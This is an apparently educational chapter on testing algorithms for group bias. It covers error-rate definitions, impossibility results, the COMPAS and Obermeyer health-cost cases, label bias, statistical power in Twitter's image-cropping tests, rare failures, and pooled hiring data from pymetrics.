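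The *false positive rate* is the share of honest people whom the program flags. It is 100 out of 500 in group A (20 percent) and 40 out of 800 in group B (5 percent). An unequal rate harms honest people in the group with the higher rate. Here, an honest person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

The *false negative rate* is the share of people understating their income whom the program missed, which is 20 percent in both groups. If it were higher in one group, that group's tax evaders would go undetected more often, which is unfair to everyone else. The harm is more direct when being flagged brings help. If a program used to find patients who need extra care has a high false negative rate, many sick people go without that care.

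The *false discovery rate* is the share of people flagged by the program who were honest. It is 100 out of 500 in group A and 40 out of 200 in group B, again 20 percent in both. The remaining 80 percent is the program's *precision*. If the false discovery rate were higher in one group, inspectors would more often investigate its members needlessly and would have reason to take those flags less seriously.

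The false positive rate is the share of honest people who are wrongly flagged, and the false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are honest. In group B, the same 40 wrongly flagged people give a false positive rate of 5% (40 of 800 honest members) and a false discovery rate of 20% (40 of 200 flagged members).

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from US employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, the law's term for unequal impact in hiring and promotion. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, discussed how adverse impact law may apply to AI hiring tools.

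The four-fifths rule is easy to apply but rather crude. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, callback rates of 6.45 and 9.65 percent give a ratio of 0.67, which fails. In the much larger experiment by Kline and colleagues, rates of 23 and 25 percent give a ratio of 0.92, which passes, although the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance with so many applications. An employer who hires four of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, but hiring one more woman would close the gap.

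The ratio also depends on which result the tester treats as favourable. If the tax office investigates 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, then 98 and 99 percent are left alone, a ratio of 0.99. But members of the first group are twice as likely to be investigated. For a rare burden, it makes more sense to compare how often it falls on each group.

Comparing selection rates doesn't require a record of who deserved to be selected, so errors in such records can't distort the comparison. But because the comparison ignores who deserved selection, an employer could equalize the rates by choosing men carefully and women at random. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates a sensible aim in employment and admissions but difficult to justify when predicting crime.

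The rule may not survive in its present form. A Justice Department opinion concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so push employers towards race-based decisions (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). The commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

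### Why equal precision leaves unequal false positive rates

In the tax example, the program has the same precision in both groups and misses the same share of evaders, but its false positive rates are 20 and 5 percent. Chouldechova gives an identity that explains why. In it, *p* is a group's base rate, PPV is the precision ("positive predictive value"), and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

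In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the property, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a precision of 80 percent, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the property gives the rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

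For the two groups:

- Group A: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20
- Group B: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05

Only the first factor differs between the groups. Group A has more evaders to find, so at the same precision it also has more wrong flags, and those fall on fewer honest people.

The tax office can make the false positive rates equal, but it then has to give up equal precision or equal false negative rates. Suppose it sets a false positive rate of 5 percent in group A and keeps precision at 80 percent. It can then wrongly flag only 25 people there and correctly flag only 100. It misses 400 of the 500 evaders instead of 100. It could instead accept a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups and keep the false negative rates equal. It would then flag 160 honest people in group B along with the 160 evaders, so half the flags in that group would be wrong.

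Chouldechova thinks giving up equal precision may be the best choice in at least some cases. One way to do this is to set a different cutoff for each group. The obvious objection is that two people with identical scores could then get different results purely because of their group. A paired test would count each such case as a flip.

### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova showed that if two groups have different base rates and a program is equally precise in both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. An exception is a program that flags some people, all of them correctly, because its false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate.

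Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions:

1. *Calibration within groups*: among people who receive a score of, say, 30 percent, 30 percent have the property in each group.
2. People without the property receive the same average score in both groups.
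3. People with the property receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the program can predict everyone's outcome perfectly. A short calculation explains this. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Write *x* for the average score of people without the property and *y* for the average of those with it. Then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to

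*p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*

With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, *x* would have to equal 1 − *y* in one group and (1 − *y*)/4 in the other. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the program with human officials would not avoid the conflict.

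These results don't establish which measure an organisation should make equal across groups, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. Somebody has to choose, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model, and the choice depends on how being flagged affects people and which mistakes are worse.

The impossibility results do not explain every gap, either. If the tax program's precision in group A were only 60 percent, its false positive rate there would be 53 percent. Equal precision would still leave a rate of 20 percent because of the identity, but the other 33 points would come from poorer predictions, which the office might be able to improve. Better prediction also shrinks the unavoidable part. With precision of 95 percent in both groups and the same false negative rate, the false positive rates fall to about 4 and 1 percent. An organisation that cites the impossibility results in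 its defence should therefore have to calculate how much of its own gap they explain.

### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. The table uses ProPublica's counts, in which anyone with a score above 4 is flagged.

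| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants because, among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged with a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a flag is about equally reliable for both groups, since 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white ones had a new arrest.

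The two sets of figures are consistent, and because the base rates differ, some gap in the error rates was inevitable. Chouldechova calculates that to give Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants at the same precision, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested.

Northpointe's supporters can reasonably say that a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, but such a score can still keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. Differences in criminal history don't fully explain the gap in false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times higher after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to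 release before trial, so the false positive rate deserves a lot of weight. The gap does not show that COMPAS used race as a reason, and no choice of cutoff would have satisfied both sides.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake that affects the two sides' measures differently. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset included too many people with new arrests, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting this barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is a share of people with the same outcome, but it lowers precision. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica measured them, the identity gives a precision of about 52 percent instead of 61. A company that tests a product on a sample with unusually many positive cases will also overstate the product's precision.

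### When the label is biased

The false positive, false negative and false discovery rates all depend on the *label*, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict and that testers check its predictions against. For COMPAS the label is a new arrest, but the courts care about new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so many people with no new arrest may have committed new crimes.

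Measuring a program's errors against arrests can hide a disparity if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. Suppose that in each of two groups, 200 people in every 1,000 commit a crime, and police arrest 150 of them in group A but only 75 in group B. Tested against arrest records, a program that predicts arrests perfectly has a false positive rate, false negative rate and false discovery rate of zero in both groups, yet it misses 25 percent of the actual offenders in group A and 62.5 percent in group B. It flags 15 percent of group A and 7.5 percent of group B, but a tester who trusts the arrest records will attribute that difference to a higher crime rate in group A.

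Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call this problem *label bias* and show that giving a model more information can make it worse. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer offences, and so may be less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested for any offence. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but makes it worse at predicting crime. A developer who checks the model against arrest records will prefer the version that predicts crime less accurately.

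Nobody has a complete record of crimes, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate the true outcomes in their study of arrests. They showed under what conditions extra information does harm, but not how often real risk scores meet those conditions.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

In a rare case from health care, researchers could compare a biased label with something closer to the truth. US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically flagged patients for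 the program if they were above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Around the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of medical need. Cost and need usually go together, because sicker patients tend to receive more care. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of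 the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

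A new model would probably not achieve all of that increase, because the swap relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black for a model that predicted total cost, 21 percent for one that predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7 percent for one that predicted chronic conditions. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the 46.5 percent to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which overstates what the experiment with new labels found.

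Routine tests would have missed the problem. Changing a patient's race in a paired test would not have changed any results, because race was not an input. Checked against the label, the predictions would have looked almost equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5 percent of risk scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those selected, so the program chose them at roughly 1.6 times the rate of white patients. Under the four-fifths rule, it would have appeared to disadvantage white patients.

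Obermeyer and colleagues could see the bias because they knew what the algorithm was predicting and had a second measure of the outcome. They linked each score to diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings from the hospital's records. Outside researchers usually don't have such records or know what an algorithm is predicting. The second measure isn't perfect, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the true gap in health may be larger than the study found.

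There was a case for predicting cost. The program was partly meant to save money, the data was readily available, and other developers did the same. Doctors also made the final decision on most patients, but their judgement did little to change the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2 percent, and it would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

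The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The model's other inputs and its training process stayed the same.

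Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should record who chose the target, what the alternatives were and why any stand-in represents the real goal. Such a record would have disclosed the choice of cost, but it would not have shown that cost represents need less well for Black patients. Somebody would still have had to check cost against another measure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested AEquity, a tool for choosing between labels, and reports that it could identify the least biased of the three labels with a sample of 1,024 patients. Somebody still had to supply that label as an option.

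### Testing without recorded group membership

All these comparisons require the tester to know which group each person belongs to. Many organisations lack this information, either because they never asked for it or because the law restricts what they may collect and use.

Asking people their race is usually the best way to record it. The hospital's race data came from patients' own reports, whereas ProPublica used the sheriff's office's classification of defendants, which may not match their own descriptions. But some people decline to answer, and if they fare differently from those who answer, the comparison will be wrong. Broad categories also lose information. Obermeyer and colleagues put everyone who identified as Black in one group, so they could not study patients with several racial identities separately.

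In the US, less of this data may soon be available. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes the EEOC's July 2026 vote to propose ending the requirement that employers report their workforce demographics. Employers could still collect the data voluntarily.

The main alternative is to infer race or ethnicity from a person's surname and address. Census data can provide the racial makeup of people with a given surname and the share of each group that lives in a given area. Bayes' rule combines them:

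P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 45 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 55 percent are white, and that an area contains 0.3 percent of the country's Black residents and 0.1 percent of its white residents. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.135 and 0.055, so someone with that surname in that area has about a 71 percent chance of being Black (0.135 divided by 0.19, the sum of the two products). The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. It can also go wrong when people change their names on marriage, and it works poorly where two groups share many surnames and live in the same areas.

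Random mistakes in inferring group membership tend to make a gap look smaller, because each recorded group contains some members of the other. Say a lender approves 400 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the inference puts a random fifth of each group in the wrong one, the recorded white group consists of 800 white applicants, 320 of them approved, and 200 Black applicants, 60 of them approved, for a rate of 38 percent. The recorded Black group has a rate of 32 percent. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six, and the ratio rises to 0.84, so the lender passes.

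A tester who knows how often people are assigned to the wrong racial group, perhaps from a smaller sample of people who reported their own race, can correct the measured gap. If the two groups are the same size and a fifth of each is misclassified, the measured gap is 60 percent of the true one, so a measured gap of six percentage points means a true gap of ten.

But the mistakes may not be random. An inference that relies heavily on address will tend to classify Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. If those neighbourhoods are richer, these may be the applicants most likely to get a loan. Suppose the inference misclassifies 200 such applicants, half of whom the lender approved, and classifies all white applicants correctly. The recorded approval rates become 25 percent for Black applicants and about 42 percent for white ones, a gap of 17 points when the true gap is ten.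 A tester who doesn't know which kind of mistake is more common can't tell whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

Surnames and addresses are also of little use for finding out who is disabled or gay, so to compare outcomes for those groups, an organisation will normally have to ask people whether they belong to them.

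## Sample size: Twitter's two tests of its image cropping

A test can miss a real disparity if it covers too few cases, even when its measure is sensible and its records of group membership are reliable. Twitter tested its automatic image cropping before release and saw no bias. A later study with fifty times as many trials per comparison found several disparities.

From 2018, Twitter cropped photographs that did not fit its feed. A model trained on eye-tracking data gave each point in a picture a *saliency* score, a prediction of how strongly that point would attract a viewer's eye. The software then cropped around the highest-scoring point. If a picture contained two people far apart, the preview often showed only one of them.

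Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the pretest. The company compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and male faces with female ones. In each trial, testers joined two faces into one image in random order and recorded which face contained the point the model scored highest. They ran 200 trials for each pair of groups. If the model were unbiased, each group's face would contain that point in about half the trials. Twitter said its analyses had not shown racial or gender bias.

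In September 2020, a white university employee noticed that Twitter's preview consistently showed him instead of his Black colleague. BBC's *Twitter finds racial bias in image-cropping AI* reports that other users found the same pattern with pictures of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell. These examples could not show how common the problem was, because people tend to share the striking ones. The researcher Vinay Prabhu ran a more systematic test with 92 pairs of standardised photographs, and the preview showed the Black face in 52 of them (Gizmodo, 2020).

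Twitter then had its own staff test the model again. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) reports 10,000 trials per comparison on photographs of celebrities. The model chose white women over Black men 63.5 percent of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the other main results as distances from an even split: 8 points in favour of women over men (58 percent to 42), 4 for white people over Black people, 7 for white women over Black women and 2 for white men over Black men.

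The study found a racial difference in the same direction as the users' examples. Some users had also posted pictures in which the crop chose a man over a woman, but the study found that it favored women.

### What 200 trials can detect

A *confidence interval* is a range around a measured result that allows for chance. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 percent of their 95 percent intervals would contain the true value. For a share *p* measured in *n* independent trials, the usual approximation uses the same margin of error as Themis:

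*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 200 trials and an even split, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/200), or about 7 percentage points. An even result is therefore compatible with a true rate from 43 to 57 percent, which includes the 54 percent that the 2021 study found for white people over Black people. Prabhu's result of 52 out of 92 has a margin of about 10 points, so it is compatible with a modest preference for either group.

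*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a bias of a given size when the bias exists. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the result of a 200-trial test is statistically significant if the model chooses one group about 114 times or more. If the model's true rate of choosing white faces is 54 percent, it will choose them 108 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The count will reach 114 in about one test in five, so the power is roughly 20 percent. If the true rate is 58 percent, the average is 116 and the power is 62 percent.

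To find the number of trials needed for 80 percent power, a common target, let *d* be the bias, measured as the distance from 50 percent:

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / *d*]²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. The table applies both calculations to the biases found in 2021.

| Bias in the 2021 study | True rate | Power with 200 trials | Trials for 80% power |
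|---|---|---|---|
| White men over Black men | 52% | 9% | 4,900 |
| White people over Black people | 54% | 20% | 1,220 |
| White women over Black women | 57% | 51% | 400 |
| Women over men | 58% | 62% | 300 |
| White women over Black men | 63.5% | 97% | 105 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. The pretest was large enough to detect the biggest disparity, between white women and Black men, but it did not compare those subgroups.

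Low power also exaggerates the biases that a test finds. In a 200-trial test, a measured bias must be at least about 7 points to be statistically significant, so a test that detected the 4-point racial bias would have made it look nearly twice its actual size.

Making several comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. If no bias exists, four independent comparisons at the 5 percent level will produce at least one false alarm about 19 percent of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by four. That would have cut the pretest's power to about 9 percent for a 4-point bias and 41 percent for an 8-point one, so a tester who wants to avoid false alarms needs even more trials.

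Biases of a few percentage points are not unusual. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in language models, ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points and averaging 3.4. The final stage of testing used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs, but the 95 percent interval still included zero for 17 of the 52 biases.

The same difficulty arises in education. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) simulated tests of whether a model predicts a student outcome equally well for two groups. Borchers measured accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a random student with the outcome above a random student without it. With 500 students in each group, the test reached 80 percent power only if this probability differed by at least 0.1 between the groups. When one group made up 90 percent of the students, power stayed low even with 2,000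 students in total. Borchers notes that studies declaring such models fair have typically not considered power.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) studies tests for bias in the internal activity of language models, and argues that when a test is too small to detect the bias, "the honest report is 'underpowered,' not 'unbiased.'" Twitter's statement that it had not found evidence of bias was true, but most readers would have taken it as reassurance. If the company had added that 200 trials could easily miss a preference of several points, readers would have known that the result offered little reassurance.

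### Did the pretest simply have bad luck?

If the biases in the pretest's images were the same as in 2021, the pretest had about a 30 percent chance (0.80 × 0.38) of missing both the 4-point racial bias and the 8-point gender bias. Low power alone could therefore explain why Twitter saw neither.

Another possible explanation is that the two tests used different face images. Twitter's account of the pretest doesn't identify the images, give the counts or state what split would have counted as bias. A 2021 finding makes this explanation more likely. In a small additional sample, Yee and colleagues found that the model chose Asian faces over white ones about 60 percent of the time. The pretest also compared those two groups, and 200 trials would have had about 81 percent power to detect a preference that large. With that comparison included, the chance of missing all three biases falls to about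 6 percent. That figure is rough because the 60 percent result has a margin of error of 4 points, but it suggests that something besides bad luck may have been involved.

### Ten thousand trials, 213 photographs

For the 2021 study, the same formula gives a margin of ±1 point, the margin Yee and colleagues report. But the researchers drew the photographs at random, with repeats, from pools of 1,348 Black men, 621 Black women, 606 white men and 213 white women, so the 10,000 trials did not involve 10,000 different pairs of people.

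In the comparison of white women with Black men, each white woman's photograph therefore appeared an average of about 47 times. Extra trials with the same photographs add little information, as with a thousand résumé pairs that all swap Emily for Lakisha. A million trials would reduce the reported margin of error to a tenth of a percentage point without adding any new faces. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, notes that, in general, treating repeated samples as independent understates the true error.

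A more realistic margin depends on the number of photographs. Suppose each photograph has a fixed score and the two groups' scores don't really differ. Across all possible pairs, the share won by one group then varies by chance with a variance of

(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12 × *n*₁ × *n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the pools. Hai and Li use this formula to decide when a bias test has found more than chance. For pools of 213 and 1,348 it gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points and a margin of about ±4. The 10,000 trials were thus worth about as much as 550 trials with new people each time. The calculation is only approximate for Twitter's study, because joining two photographs can change their scores.

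The 13.5-point preference for white women over Black men is still far too large to be chance. So is the 7-point preference for white women over Black women, which has a margin of about 4.5 points. But the preference for white men over Black men was only 2 points, with a margin of nearly 3, so a new set of celebrities might well show no preference or the opposite one.

Yee and colleagues limited their claim of statistical significance to "the dataset", and ±1 is correct for those photographs. The wider margin matters for estimating how the model treats people in general. Even that margin covers only people photographed in the same way as the celebrities, who may look quite different from the people in an ordinary user's snapshots.

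### What the model may have responded to

Yee and colleagues also scored each photograph separately and compared the scores. The preference for women remained, but the preference for white women over Black women shrank. Among men, the racial preference reversed in favour of Black men. The model's score for a face evidently depended on what else was in the picture. Resizing all the photographs to the same height made no significant difference.

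Yee and colleagues suggest that the model favoured high contrast, though they call the evidence speculative. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. The highest-scoring point was sometimes an eye, and dark eyes stand out more against light skin. Women's faces also tend to have more contrast than men's, partly because of make-up. Yee and colleagues add that this kind of explanation would not excuse the disparity. The highest-scoring point was sometimes on text or a logo instead of a face, so some of the apparent preference for a group may have come from clothing or backgrounds.

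Prabhu's 92 trials seemed to support the idea that the model favours faces that contrast with their background, because the faces appeared on plain white and the model favoured the Black face in 52 trials. But that is weak evidence, and a larger test on faces from the same database went the other way. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane placed two faces at opposite ends of a long, narrow image with a white block between them. The model favoured white men over Black men in 294 of 500 trials, and white women over Black women in 448. If contrast with the background were the main cause, Black faces should have done better against the white background.

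The 448 wins amount to 90 percent, compared with 63.5 percent in Twitter's study of the same model. The sampling error in both studies is far too small to explain the difference, so the difference must come from the images. Prabhu and colleagues found that changing the shape of the images, the lighting or the background colour could radically alter which group won, and they warn that a company could exploit this to get whatever result it wanted. Doubling the number of trials while using only one kind of image makes the result more precise, but only for that kind of image.

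The two studies also got different results on whether the software cropped women's photographs to their bodies, but they tested different kinds of pictures. Yee and colleagues examined 100 general celebrity photographs of each sex and found at most three crops per group that missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports jersey. Prabhu and colleagues used 336 full-length photographs of women on the red carpet at awards shows, posed in front of walls of logos. They judged that 138 of the crops (41 percent) focused on the body, often because the model had picked a logo at that height.

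### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some outputs are so offensive that even a very low rate matters. A test may well contain none of them, in which case the confidence interval above has a margin of zero. The same flaw can make Themis stop too early.

The *rule of three* gives a better answer. If failures occur independently at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

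*p* = 3/*n*

So after 200 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as one age group or one sex, if *n* counts only the patients in that subgroup.

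In 2015 Google Photos, which labels users' pictures automatically, tagged photographs of a Black couple as "gorillas". One of the two, the software developer Jacky Alcine, alerted Google. According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, the company said it was "appalled" and promised immediate action. It was also working on better recognition of dark-skinned faces and a list of words to treat carefully in photographs of people.

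A large pretest could have missed this. Suppose a company tests such a product on 100,000 photographs of people, 5,000 of whom are Black, and the label never appears. The upper limit on the error rate for Black people is 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent, rather than 3/100,000, because results for white people are little evidence of how often the system makes this mistake with Black people. If users then upload ten million photographs of Black people, as many as 6,000 could receive the label. To be confident that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need to test about three million photographs of Black people with no failures. It would need more if many of the photographs showed the same people in the same light, since failures on similar photographs would tend to occur together.

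Nobody is likely to collect three million photographs to test one label, but testers can count a more common event instead. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if harm is rare enough, finding none in a test of limited size is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the inputs. The result depends on what counts as harm, and a definition that includes more outputs raises the rate. Google's testers might have counted every animal label applied to a person, which would presumably happen more often than "gorilla" alone and would have warned them of the worse mistake.

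Testers can also measure how close the system came to failing. A model that labels images usually gives each possible label a score, so testers can search for photographs on which an offensive label scored almost high enough to be chosen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models. They estimate the probability *p* that each test query produces an unwanted output, even if it has not yet done so, and convert it to a score of −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. They extend the line to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be.

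Jones and colleagues used 900 test queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They studied outputs such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals, so it is not yet known how well the method works for discriminatory ones. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those the system will receive in use, so a test set with few photographs of dark-skinned people would make its forecasts misleading too.

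### Equal rates would not have removed the harm

A larger pretest might have led Twitter to adjust the model until the crop favored each group in half the trials. Yee and colleagues argue that this would not have been enough. Twitter could have achieved equal rates by tossing a coin to decide whom to show, but the preview would still have cut someone out of the picture.

They argue that the meaning of a crop depends on its context. Cutting the darker-skinned person out of a picture of two software engineers conveys something different from cutting that person out of a picture of two criminals, but a count of wins treats the two crops alike. A preview that shows a woman's body without her head can demean her even if the model chose the crop because of the number on her shirt, since viewers don't know how the software works. Whichever group the model favoured, it also took the choice of crop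 away from the person who posted the photograph.

Automatic cropping kept photographs to a consistent size, let people see more posts at a glance and spared users from cropping each picture for several kinds of screen. Yee and colleagues accept that it may suit settings with smaller audiences and less sensitive material. They also considered choosing the crop at random, with higher-scoring points more likely to be selected. This would stop a tiny difference in scores from deciding every crop, but the same photograph might be cropped differently each time. They preferred to show the whole picture where possible, or to let users choose the focal point.

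In October 2020, months before it published the larger study, Twitter had promised to rely less on automatic cropping, so the users' examples were enough to start the change. In March 2021 it began testing a version of its phone apps that showed photos with standard proportions in full. In May it released that version to everyone, with a preview that showed users how a picture would look before they posted it. The BBC reported that the company planned to remove the algorithm from its website in the following months.

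## Averages that hide disparities: a hiring vendor's records

Twitter's test had too few trials, but a test with millions of cases can also miss a disparity if it averages over decisions that should be examined separately. A company that sells hiring software may run hundreds of models, one for each job. Suppose it screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each job.

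| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |

The vendor can truthfully report equal overall selection rates, although in each job one group's selection rate is half the other's. Even with a million applicants, each group's pooled rate would still be 60 percent.

Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose the selection rate is 80 percent for both groups in job 1 and 40 percent for both groups in job 2. If 80 percent of group A's applications are for job 1 and 80 percent of group B's are for job 2, the pooled selection rates are 72 percent for group A and 48 percent for group B, a ratio of 0.67.

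### Four million applications

The vendor pymetrics screens job applicants with short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each role, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022. These cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers treated anyone the model did not recommend as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read.

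Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The rates for Asian and Hispanic applicants, 53.3 and 56.8 percent, also pass.

The researchers then tested each position separately. They flagged a position if a group failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, they flagged 82, or 10.62 percent. Those 82 received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.87 percent of the total. For Asian applicants, they flagged 5.32 percent of positions, which received 14.74 percent of applications from Asian applicants.

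The 25.87 percent is a share of applications from Black applicants, although the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, gives it as a share of the applicants themselves. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one flagged position was 30.7 percent. Not all of the applications in the 25.87 percent failed because of the disparity. If the flagged positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications would have passed the first stage. That is still a large loss, at 7.45 percent of all applications from Black applicants.

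In *Q&A* (Smith 2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana describes a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. She says this is roughly the pattern they found. The published counts suggest, though, that large disparities are hidden more by averaging them with jobs that have little or no disparity than by opposite disparities cancelling out. Only four of 877 positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so few jobs had a large disparity in that direction. Suppose nine jobs select 58 percent of both groups, and a tenth selects 58 percent of one group and 29 percent of the other. The pooled ratio is 0.95, even though no job favours the group with the lower rate.

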